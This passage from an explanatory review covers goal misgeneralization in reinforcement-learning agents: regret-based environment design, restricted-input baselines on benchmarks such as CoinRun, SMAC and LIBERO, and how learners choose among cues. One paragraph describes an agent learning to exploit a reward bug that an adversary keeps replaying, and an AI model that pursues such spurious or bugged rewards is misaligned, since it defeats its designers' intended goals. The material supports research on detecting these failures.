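The deployment levels follow one of the distributions that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there is no higher than its worst-case regret. Its worst-case regret is at most ε above the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. That minimum is zero, because the policy sees the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. The regret in deployment is therefore at most ε.

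Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be an approximate minimax regret policy. A designer who wants protection against every shift within the level space therefore needs such a policy, though other training methods might happen to find one.

The theorem assumes a perfect adversary. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound weakens from ε to ε + η. This matters little when η is small, but an adversary that never finds the levels where the cheese has moved has an η close to 1, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives a related guarantee with a similar condition. If the agent and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain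 by changing its strategy alone, and the rewards meet certain requirements, the agent can solve every solvable level.

An adversary that selects levels for low returns doesn't work, although it would be simpler to build than one that selects for high regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner game, walls cut the cheese off from the mouse in around 80% of the adversary's stored levels in most runs, compared with 18% of the ordinary generated ones. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. A maze with unreachable cheese has zero regret because no policy could do better in it, so adversaries that select for regret soon drop such mazes.

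### Levels the agent can't fully see

The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese in one of two identical closed boxes, and the mouse has time to open only one. Whatever it does, its expected regret is at least ½ in one of the two versions. The minimum worst-case regret is now ½ instead of zero, and a mouse can achieve it even if it misses visible cheese half the time in other mazes. The theorem still holds in a weaker form, with this minimum added to ε.

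In practice the adversary may get stuck on the boxes. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out that once the agent has reached the lowest possible bound on regret, the adversary will only choose levels where regret can't fall further. They propose a refined objective, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues think a refinement along these lines could restore the guarantee. The gridworlds used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem because the agent sees the whole level. The problem could arise in CoinRun, where the screen shows only part of the level.

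### Replaying and editing levels

No one can search every maze for the worst one, so practical methods approximate the adversary. These methods are called unsupervised environment design, and researchers developed them mainly to make agents more capable. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that random sampling becomes less likely to find useful levels as the number of possible designs grows. It also becomes less likely to produce rare combinations, such as cheese that is neither in the corner nor on the dish.

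The simpler of the two methods in the gridworld experiments is robust prioritized level replay. It keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and repeats two kinds of cycle, with about two of the first for each of the second:

1. In a generating cycle, the program draws 256 new levels from the ordinary generator. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. Levels with high estimates replace those with lower ones in the buffer.
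2. In a replay cycle, the program picks levels from the buffer, favouring those with the highest estimates and, to a small extent, those it hasn't played for a while. The agent plays these levels and learns from them by PPO, and the program updates their estimates.

The agent learns only in replay cycles because otherwise most of its training would still come from ordinary mazes.

The second method, ACCEL, adds a third step after each replay cycle. It makes twelve small random changes to every level it has just used, has the agent play the changed levels, and stores those with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, a change could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but it never moved the cheese. A maze with the cheese away from the corner can therefore produce many similar mazes with the cheese in the same place.

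This copying matters most when such mazes are very rare. The smallest share tested was 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. In 200 million training steps, ACCEL draws about 1.6 million new levels from the generator, of which only about 16 on average have the cheese moved. Robust prioritized level replay draws twice as many new levels and gets about 31 such mazes on average, but it can only replay them as they are.

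### Estimating the regret

Both methods depend on the best return achievable in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators. The max-latest estimator subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level, which requires no knowledge of the game. The oracle-latest estimator replaces the agent's highest return with the true maximum, which a separate program computes by solving the level.

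In the mazes, solving a level means finding the shortest path to the cheese. If that path has d steps, the maximum return is γ to the power d − 1. Keys and chests is harder because the order of collection matters. Each level allows at most three chests to be opened, and the program tries all 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and three chests. Trying every order would be infeasible in a large game, but the oracle is only meant to show what a better estimator could achieve.

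The two estimators can give completely different estimates for the mazes that matter most. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.999, as in the experiments.

| What has happened in the maze | Oracle-latest | Max-latest |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse has never reached the cheese | 0.98 | 0 |
| The mouse once reached it by accident in 30 steps, but now always misses it | 0.98 | 0.97 |
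| The mouse now always takes the shortest route to it | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the mouse is making the worst possible mistake, but the max-latest estimator gives a regret of zero because the record contains no reward from that maze. Reaching the reward once by accident is enough to correct this. Such accidents are common in a small maze, since a policy chooses its moves partly at random, but much less common in a game that requires several correct steps in a row.

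### What the adversaries achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran both methods with both estimators in the three gridworlds described earlier, using the same shares of distinguishing levels as they did for domain randomization.

In the corner game, all the adversarial methods were robust at a share of 1%, and some at lower shares, whereas plain domain randomization needed about 10%. In the other two games, at least one adversarial method also worked at shares where domain randomization failed. ACCEL with the oracle did best by a wide margin. It was robust in all three games at every share above zero, even though the generator supplied only a handful of useful levels at the lowest of these shares.

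The levels that the adversaries chose support the explanation. With one exception, in keys and chests, they played a larger share of distinguishing levels than the generator produced. The share they played fell as the generator's share fell, and every method stopped working once the generator's share was low enough. The theorem has no such threshold, so these adversaries are clearly not the ideal one it describes.

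The adversarial runs also took about twice as long as domain randomization (80 minutes against 40 in the maze games), because the agent plays many levels that it doesn't learn from. The extra computing time doesn't seem to be the main reason the adversarial methods did better, at least in the dish game. There, agents trained with domain randomization for 1,500 million steps still did worse at the lowest shares than agents trained with most of the adversarial methods for 200 million.

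The adversarial methods were also much less sensitive than domain randomization to how conspicuous the cue was. When the dish filled more channels of the agent's input, they performed about as well as before and amplified distinguishing levels to the same extent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra channels don't stop the adversary from detecting high regret, even if they affect how the agent responds. This is one of the better arguments for the approach, because designers rarely know which features will be conspicuous to a network.

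### Maps of where the cheese is safe to move

An average score can hide the places where an agent still fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for these places in the corner game by building 122 levels with the same walls and mouse starting point, moving only the cheese. They coloured each square of the maze by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

With stronger methods or a larger share of levels with moved cheese, the agents succeeded at more of the positions. The change was gradual, so an agent can stop running to the corner in part of the maze and still ignore cheese elsewhere. Some agents also had blind spots, positions where they still failed. Each map shows one trained agent, the first of eight, in one arrangement of walls, so the locations of the blind spots may not mean much. The blind spots do show that the adversary had left high-regret levels uncorrected.

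A similar search can find weaknesses in a trained agent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, applies one to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps one difficult situation for each area the ball could be in, so it can't concentrate on a single weakness. It repeatedly alters these situations and keeps the ones with higher regret, measured against other trained policies. A designer could look for a maze agent's blind spots in the same way, without listing every position of the cheese.

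### Levels that the generator never makes

If the level generator always puts the cheese in the corner, robust prioritized level replay can't select a level that distinguishes getting the cheese from reaching the corner. Picking the hardest levels only makes the mouse better at reaching the corner. The same would happen in CoinRun as published.

Whether edits solve this depends on what they can change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions of ACCEL:

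| Version | What an edit can do to the cheese in the corner game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (used in the main experiments) | Nothing | Amplifies moved cheese if the generator supplies some |
| Constant | Always resets it, to a random spot as often as the generator does and otherwise to the corner | Worse than identity |
| Binomial | Leaves it alone about 35% of the time and otherwise resets it as above | Between the two |
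| Unrestricted | Always moves it to a random spot | Works even when the generator never moves the cheese |

The constant version did worse than the identity version, even though it can create distinguishing levels and the identity version can't. This is probably because it also destroys them. If the generator moves the cheese in one maze in a thousand, then 999 of every 1,000 edited copies of a useful maze have the cheese back in the corner. The identity version keeps the useful mazes that have already turned up, which helps more than a small chance of making new ones when such mazes are rare.

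The unrestricted version worked at a share of zero with both estimators. This is the most impressive result for the adversary, but it also needs the most qualification, because a designer who can write an edit that moves the cheese could also have moved it in the generator. The adversary does spare the designer from working out which of many possible edits matters and how often to apply it. A designer with twenty settings, for example, could make all of them editable and use the regret estimates to find the useful combinations. But the adversary can't vary a feature that no setting or edit changes.

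### Wrong estimates in keys and chests

ACCEL with the max-latest estimator was the exception to the good results, doing worse than plain domain randomization in keys and chests. The adversary failed to amplify the distinguishing levels, which have ten keys and only three chests. An agent seldom opens many chests by chance when there are so few, so the highest recorded return stays low, and so does the estimated regret.

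Inaccurate scores hurt ACCEL more than robust prioritized level replay here, apparently because of the flexibility that helped it elsewhere. ACCEL copies and alters the levels with the highest scores, so when the scores are wrong, it produces more of the wrong levels. With the oracle, ACCEL was robust in the same game, so the problem was the score estimates.

This is a serious problem for the approach, because larger games will be more like keys and chests than like a small maze. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments, since computing it requires the optimal policy. Researchers have tried several substitutes, including two described in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that train additional policies. PAIRED trains a second agent,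 the antagonist, and measures how much better it does than the first. FARR trains a new policy to solve each level it scores, which takes a lot of compute if learning a level takes many steps.

A second agent may also introduce errors. In a car-racing game, Jiang found that PAIRED often exploited differences between the two agents by producing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The regret estimate can also miss a spurious cue. If both agents learn to run to the corner, neither does better when the cheese moves, so the estimated regret is again zero.

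Estimators that need less compute use the critic's predictions or a record of past returns. According to *PACE* (2026), the first kind inherits the critic's errors, while the second avoids this bias but varies a lot between measurements. *PACE* instead scores a level by how much training on it changes the network's parameters. This might help with the moved cheese, because a mouse whose critic predicts a reward in the corner should get a large correction when it finds the corner empty.

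*Dreaming in Code* uses another recent score, learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This suits the usual purpose of these methods, which is to give the agent tasks slightly beyond its current ability. But a level that the agent never solves has no learnability, so this score, like max-latest, would give no priority to a maze in which the mouse always ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learnability as a possible alternative that researchers had not yet studied for goal misgeneralization.

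### How much regret it takes to leave the corner

Later work on the corner game helps explain why raising the regret should matter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trained agents on fixed mixtures, with no adversary, in a version of the game without inner walls. In a typical run, the agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. It stayed in each of the first two stages for a long time, then left abruptly. This happened even when the cheese was at a random spot in 60% of the mazes.

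The paper explains these stages with a theory of an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity. Such a learner can prefer a simple policy to a better but more complex one until it has seen n* episodes, where

n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Moving the cheese more often increases the difference in regret between the corner policy and the cheese policy. If an adversary made this difference ten times larger, the learner would need somewhat less than a tenth as many episodes to abandon the corner policy. This is an extrapolation, since the theory assumes a fixed distribution of levels and an adversary keeps changing it. The link between the idealised learner and ordinary training is also an open question. But the formula fits the finding that longer training and a larger share of distinguishing levels can partly substitute for each other.

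### A correct reward in the rare levels

Like varying the generator by hand, the approach assumes that the level space contains levels that distinguish the rewarded goal from the spurious cues, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the first. They point to simulators and learned models that can generate whole environments, which would give an adversary far more to search than a few settings. They also argue that more capable AI systems should make more capable adversaries, so the method could improve along with the agents it is meant to correct. It seems plausible that this would help find rare levels in a large space, but it would help with Shah and colleagues' example of an assistant that books restaurants during a pandemic only if the simulator could produce a pandemic.

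Greater capability does not make the second assumption safer, and the adversary makes errors in the reward more dangerous. Suppose that in one maze in 100,000, a bug also rewards the mouse for pushing against a certain wall. Under domain randomization, the mouse would hardly ever see that maze. With an adversary that uses the max-latest estimator, a single accidental push records a high return for the maze. Every later visit in which the mouse only fetches the cheese then counts as high regret, so the adversary keeps replaying the maze until the mouse learns to push the wall. Designers who use such an adversary should therefore inspect the levels in its buffer, which will contain reward bugs as well as spurious cues.

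Regret is also a crude measure of how bad a failure is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects to judging agents only by their distance from the best possible result, because an agent can fall short of it and still leave things better than if nobody had deployed it. A mouse that misses a second piece of cheese and a mouse that destroys one already in the larder may have the same regret. The adversary would then give both mazes the same priority, unless the designer made the reward for destroying the cheese much lower.

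## The case for testing a generator with agents that see only part of the input

An adversary can choose only among levels that some setting or edit can produce, so somebody still has to notice that the coin never moves. One way to find out is to train a restricted-input baseline, which here is an agent that can't see the coin. If it earns nearly as much reward as an agent that can, something else in the levels must be leading it to the coin. The test compares the two agents in ordinary levels, so it doesn't need any levels with a moved coin. The Sonic agent that learned to play from the scoreboard alone was a restricted-input baseline.

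*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) argues that comparing a new agent only with random behaviour or the most common answer is too weak a test. Every training set has regularities, so the agent must beat simpler agents that exploit them to show that it can do the task.

### Erasing the coin

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure for datasets. The researcher decides which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch and tests it on the reduced examples. A designer could apply this to CoinRun as follows:

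1. Decide what to hide. The agent is supposed to look for the coin, so the designer hides the coin.
2. Erase the coin from every picture the agent receives, in training and in testing. Cobbe and colleagues give the agent a picture of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character, so this means painting a few pixels to match the background. (A black patch would just be a different picture of a coin.) The coin itself stays in the level, and touching it still earns the reward.
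3. Train a new agent on these pictures, with the same network, levels and number of steps as the ordinary agent.
4. Compare its success in new levels with the ordinary agent's and with chance.

In the game as published, the restricted agent should do almost as well as the ordinary one, because running right leads to the coin whether or not the agent can see it. The designer would then know that the levels don't require the agent to look for the coin. This is a prediction that Koch and colleagues did not test. They made the coin invisible only for agents that had trained with it in view, so their experiment tested the agents rather than the generator.

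A convenient summary is the share of the ordinary agent's advantage over chance that the restricted agent keeps:

share kept = (restricted − chance) / (ordinary − chance)

A share near 1 means that the hidden input hardly matters in these levels, and a share near 0 means that agents need it. The raw success rate can mislead because even Armstrong and colleagues' script of rightward moves and jumps collects 55.5% of coins placed at random. If a restricted agent got 60% of those coins and an ordinary agent got 95%, the restricted agent would have kept only 11% of the ordinary agent's advantage over the script, which is not a concern.

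The designer can't tell from a high share what the cue is. To find out whether the restricted agent needs the end wall, for example, the designer would have to hide the wall as well.

### Battles won by the clock

The most thorough use of the test in reinforcement learning was on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is controlled by a separate agent that sees only the unit's surroundings. Together, the agents try to beat the game's built-in opponent. Researchers used SMAC for years to study cooperation between agents with limited views, and by 2022 the best methods won almost every battle.

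Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that received only two things, the number of the current time step and their own identity. These agents saw neither allies nor enemies, so all they could learn was which action to take at each moment. (The training algorithm still had access to the full state of the battle, as is usual in this field, but the policies did not.)

With MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, the restricted agents did as well as the ordinary ones in several of the battles. In others they won often, but clearly less often than the ordinary agents, and in a few they learned nothing. Ellis and colleagues then tried another algorithm, QMIX, on the battles that the restricted MAPPO agents hadn't fully solved. In one of these, two units against 64, the restricted agents did well with QMIX after learning nothing with MAPPO. The restricted agents failed under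 both algorithms in only four of the 14 battles.

As in Sonic, little was random. Each battle began with the same units in the same places, so the agents could often win by following a fixed sequence of actions without using their observations.

Ellis and colleagues therefore wrote a level generator for SMACv2. Before every battle, it draws each team's units at random from three types. It also randomises their starting positions, either by scattering one team over its half of the map and mirroring it for the enemy, or by putting the agents' team in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals. When they repeated the test, the agents that saw only the timestep and their own ID couldn't learn a good policy on any map, including those where ordinary agents won often.

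They also tested how well a predictor could estimate a trained team's expected return from the time step alone. Masking the other inputs raised the error by at most 7% of the average value in SMAC, but by at least 12% in the SMACv2 battles they tested.

The new generator has regularities of its own, though. In the mirrored battles with equal numbers, the enemy team has the same unit types as the agents' team, and its starting positions are a reflection of theirs. An agent could therefore work out the enemy's whole starting formation from its allies without seeing a single enemy. A policy that receives only the clock can't expose this, because it doesn't see the allies either. A designer who cared about scouting would need another baseline, with the allies visible and the enemies hidden. (The regularity is probably not very useful for long, since enemy health was the most informative single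 feature throughout the battles and no agent can read that off a starting formation.)

### Answering questions and finding rooms without looking

Earlier studies ran the test on agents that move around simulated houses. In Embodied Question Answering, a benchmark from 2018, an agent starts somewhere in a house with a question such as "What color is the car?" and must walk around until it can answer. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) trained a simple model that received only the question. This model beat every published model when the navigating agents started 30 or 50 steps from the object. Even a lookup that returned the most common training answer to the most similar question got 48.45% right, while the best navigating agent got 46.21% from 30 steps away and 44.32% from 50. The navigating agent did better (53.58%) only when it started ten steps away.

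A program generated the questions from templates, and all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set. The benchmark's designers had already removed questions whose answers were too predictable, but many of the remaining questions still had one especially common answer. For example, half of the answers to the question about the bathtub's colour are "grey", according to Thomason and colleagues. The question-only model scored above 50% on questions about colours and rooms but only 9% on questions about what is above, below or next to an object, which have more varied answers and are rare in training. A designer can use a breakdown like this to find the templates that need work.

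Thomason and colleagues compared this benchmark with IQUAD V1, whose generator places objects at random so that the answer can't be inferred from the question alone. To test question answering separately from navigation, they supplied the views along a correct route for the first benchmark and a map of every object for IQUAD V1.

| Benchmark (new houses or rooms) | Most common answer | Question only | Vision only | Both |
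|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied Question Answering | 19.8% | 48.8% | 44.2% | 64.0% |
| IQUAD V1 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 43.5% | 88.3% |

The best restricted model keeps 66% of the full model's advantage on the first benchmark and 4% on the second, so randomising the arrangement evidently worked.

In the Room-to-Room benchmark, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings. Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained an agent without the photographs. It reached the target 38.5% of the time in buildings it had trained in and 41.0% in new ones, compared with 56.1% and 47.5% for the agent with photographs. The photographs therefore raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points in familiar buildings but less than 7 in new ones, which fits the paper's conclusion that agents learn the look of particular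 buildings.

The blind agent's success doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is flawed, because the agent still had the directions and a graph showing which spots connect. Someone who knows where the doorways are can follow "turn left" quite far with their eyes closed. Whether this is a flaw depends on how much the designers wanted the task to depend on the photographs.

Thomason and colleagues recommend hiding vision and language in turn, because agents may not need one of them. In a task where the agent had to approach the right kitchen appliance, an agent without the question succeeded 35.6% of the time in familiar rooms, and one without vision succeeded 4.0% of the time. A researcher who hid only the images would have missed that agents could succeed without the question.

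The comparison can also depend on how the agents train. In new Room-to-Room buildings, the agent without vision scored 22.1% and the full agent 19.6% when both trained only along correct routes. When they trained by following their own choices, including mistakes, the full agent scored 21.8% and the agent without vision 13.9%.

### One scene with one task, or one scene with ten

The clearest recent results come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its generator works in three steps. First, it fills in a template, taken from descriptions of everyday human activities, to make an instruction such as "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". Then it picks a suitable scene and writes a file listing the objects and the region where each one starts. Finally, it adds the goal as a logical condition, in this case that the drawer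 is open and the bowl is inside it. In this task's file, the bowl starts somewhere in a square about five centimetres wide and the cabinet in one about two centimetres wide, so every attempt begins with nearly the same view.

LIBERO's generator could make endless tasks, but the benchmark consists of fixed suites. Human operators steered the robot through 50 demonstrations of each task, and policies usually learn by imitating these demonstrations instead of from reward. A spurious cue in LIBERO is therefore one that predicts which task the operator demonstrated, but the logic of the test is the same.

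Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on four LIBERO suites with the instructions masked out and compared it with one that had them.

| Suite | How its ten tasks differ | Vision only | Vision and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | In the layout; the robot always puts a bowl on a plate | 90.2% | 97.8% |
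| Object | In the object that the robot has to move | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | In scene and goal; each task has several stages | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | Only in the goal; the objects and their places stay the same | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial suite, a policy can identify the task from the scene alone. Each scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction specifies the right one by its location. But each layout belongs to a single task, so the policy only has to recognise the layout and repeat the movements that went with it. If the scene didn't reveal the task, a policy without the instruction should pick the wrong bowl about half the time.

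The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, and a score of 9.8% is about what guessing among them would produce. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that when the instruction is unreadable, one trained policy carries out a default task there, such as turning on the stove, and succeeds only if that happens to be the instructed task.

Lian and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality from information theory. Let v be the view, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

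I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the action and the instruction reveal about each other once the view is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the view. If every scene has only one task, the right side is zero, so a policy can't learn from the demonstrations any dependence on the instruction beyond what the view already supplies. In the Goal suite, with ten equally common tasks, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A designer can raise this limit by giving each scene more tasks, without changing the robot, the objects or the learning method.

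The same problem turned up in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, where the vision-only policy succeeded almost as often as the policy with instructions (44.6% versus 47.8%).

### Why the restricted agent has to be trained from scratch

Deleting part of a finished agent's input, instead of retraining the agent without it, can make that part seem necessary when it isn't. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted the instructions given to three finished policies, whose average success over the four suites was then 69.1%, 51.7% and 18.5%. The weakest policy, π₀, fell from 98.8% to 26.8% on the Object suite. A designer who had tested only π₀ would have concluded that the suite requires language, but the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions solved 99.6% of it. π₀ may have relied on instructions that it could have learned to do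 without, or an empty instruction may have been too unfamiliar.

*MESA* (2026), a newer robot benchmark, varies the objects and their placement from one episode to the next so that a policy will need its instructions. To check this, the researchers gave a trained policy random instructions, and it succeeded only when the instruction happened to be correct. This is good evidence that the policy follows instructions, but it doesn't rule out that another policy, trained without instructions, could find some regularity in the scenes.

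Retraining can also show that learning doesn't depend on the hidden input. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions that need a picture, but hid the pictures during training. One model still gained 19.1 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 21.2 for ordinary training. On a second benchmark it gained 3.9 points instead of 9.6. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of the questions' text, so the models were mostly learning from the wording. Without this test, a rising score after ordinary training would have looked like progress in reading diagrams.

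### A blind agent that had built a map

A restricted agent can also succeed without exploiting an artifact. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained to reach a given point in a simulated house, such as five metres north and two metres west of its start. The agent received the target's coordinates and its own position and heading, but it had no camera or touch sensor. It reached the target in 95.1% of attempts in houses it had never been in. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded in 94.0%.

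Wijmans and colleagues found that the blind agent navigated by using its memory, though a designer who assumed that navigation requires sight might take its success as proof of a leak in the houses. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and success kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. The agent felt its way along walls, and a simple classifier could detect from its internal state, with 98% accuracy, whether it had just bumped into something. When the researchers transplanted its memory into a second blind agent, that agent took shortcuts past the first one's detours. They could also reconstruct a floor plan of the free space from the memory.

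The agents did not need vision to reach the goal, but it helped them a good deal in getting there efficiently. On a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, the blind agent scored 62.9% and the agent with the camera scored 83.0%. A designer should compare the agents on whatever the hidden input is meant to improve, which may not be the success rate.

The same study includes a real artifact for comparison. Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, and it memorised the shortest paths without ever learning to follow walls. It succeeded 100% of the time in that house and 0% of the time in others, so testing in new houses was enough to distinguish it from the agent that built maps. New CoinRun levels would not expose a coinless agent that only runs right, so the designer would have to look at how the agent behaves. An agent that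 searched the level and remembered where it had been would be much less worrying than one that never turned around.

### Whether the ordinary agent uses the leak

Even when the levels leak the answer, an agent with the full input may learn the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied this in language models that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences had habits that gave the answers away, so a model that saw only those sentences was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that saw both.

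The researchers took examples that simple models had got right and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. For instance, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false when the first sentence put the girl in a green field, and true when the rewrite put her in the Sahara. A model that relied only on the second sentence would have kept its old answer. The full model had mostly learned to use both sentences. It gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% when the answer changed from "left open" to "implied".

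The finished robot policies also differ in this way. Without instructions, π₀ lost most of its success on LIBERO's Object suite, but OpenVLA-OFT, another of the three policies, scored 98.2%, compared with 98.4% with instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) likewise found that blank instructions made almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT on that suite. Both policies were trained on scenes that reveal the task, but only OpenVLA-OFT seems to have stopped using the language. Testing a restricted agent therefore can't predict what an ordinary agent will do. In CoinRun, such a test would show that an agent could succeed without looking for the coin, but researchers had to move the coin to show that agents mostly don't look for it. Researchers have similarly tested LIBERO policies by swapping the instructions or changing the layouts.

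### When the restricted agent fails

An agent's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because it may have trained too briefly or never found the first reward, even though a better learner could find the cue. In the battle of two units against 64, the restricted MAPPO agents learned nothing. If nobody had tried QMIX, that result would have suggested that the battle requires agents to see.

The cue may also be in the part of the input that the test hides. In the mazes where the goal was always a yellow line at a random spot, erasing the line leaves the agent with nothing to aim for. The agent should do badly, so the generator passes the test. But erasing the line removes both its colour and its shape, so the test can't reveal the ambiguity between them. To find it, the designer would have to train one agent on grey pictures and another with a plain yellow patch in place of the line.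 If both did well, either feature would be enough to find the goal.

Feng and colleagues built a dataset that splits a cue between two sentences. Each sentence contains a code word, and the pair determines the answer, but either word alone is equally compatible with all three answers. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right by learning nine combinations. Models that see only one sentence do no better than chance, so testing them does not reveal the cue.

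Something similar happens in real data. Feng and colleagues' model was right 70.1% of the time when given only the second sentence, and adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the examples that researchers would otherwise have classed as hard, although a person would learn almost nothing from that word. For example, given only the word "camera" from the first sentence, the model labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in front of cameras tend to be smiling.

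A restricted agent's failure shows only that this kind of learner couldn't succeed using that part of the input alone. The ordinary agent may still be using spurious cues.

### The price of each baseline

Testing with restricted agents takes little effort compared with discovering the problem after deployment, but each agent needs its own training run, which takes about another 30 hours for CoinRun. Fang and colleagues needed about three hours on eight high-end processors to train a vision-only version of a robot policy on LIBERO, starting from a model others had already trained. Repeating runs with several random seeds multiplies the computation required, as does testing the new levels after every change to the generator.

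The number of possible baselines also grows quickly. With n separate inputs, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to hide some and keep others, which is 6 for three inputs and 1,022 for ten. Hiding one input at a time requires only n baselines, but it can leave visible two other inputs that each reveal the answer.

A designer can save compute by first training an agent with a small network, for a short run, on very little input, such as the clock alone. If that agent does well, the generator has a problem and no larger run is needed. If it does badly, the designer has to decide how much more compute to use. Fitting a predictor directly to the levels or questions, without training an agent, takes even less compute.

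## The case for studying which cue the learner prefers

Testing a level generator with restricted-input baselines and then varying it will probably still leave some spurious cues in place. Designers therefore also need to know which of these cues a learner tends to adopt.

One guess is that agents adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, gives a geometric argument for this. In a space of three parameters, a goal that fixes one parameter occupies a surface, while a goal that fixes two occupies only a line, and training is more likely to land on the surface. Agents should therefore be more likely to learn "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end". A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Neither side ran an experiment, but later work on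 mazes is relevant to both ideas.

### Twelve objects and 276 pairs

In Brown and Young's 8 by 8 mazes, the goal is an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Both colour and shape can serve as cues, but position can't, because the object lies in a random square.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They added 190 agents from training runs that could include a distractor (an object that brings no reward), for a total of 298.

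The researchers put two objects in each test maze and counted how often the agent reached each one first over 100 episodes. Adding green and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Training had given the agents no reason to choose consistently in most of these pairs.

The agents' choices were nevertheless fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess player's Elo rating. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent chooses one over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

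### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls are also black. But there were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds. A designer who knew only that shape usually matters more than colour would have predicted the second agent's preference wrongly.

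Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though it had also learned to value crosses. If a designer discovers a spurious cue halfway through training, repairs the generator and continues with the same agent, the old preference may therefore remain, especially if the repaired levels never penalise it. In the two-stage runs without distractors, the old object was absent from the second stage, so preferring it did not reduce the agent's reward.

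An old preference can also prevent a new one from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker one for crosses, than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so training put less pressure on it to learn the shape. Reversing the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably, but only when the two goals shared a feature.

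### Simulating an agent's training with ten numbers

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training changes them.

The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that records the object's colour and shape, and w contains the ten latent variables. S is a 10 by 10 table, the saliency matrix, which determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. If a maze contains objects a and b, the probability that the agent reaches a first is

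P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object. The prediction then takes three steps:

1. The program starts all ten latent variables at the same value and calculates p, the probability of reaching the training goal when no other object is present.
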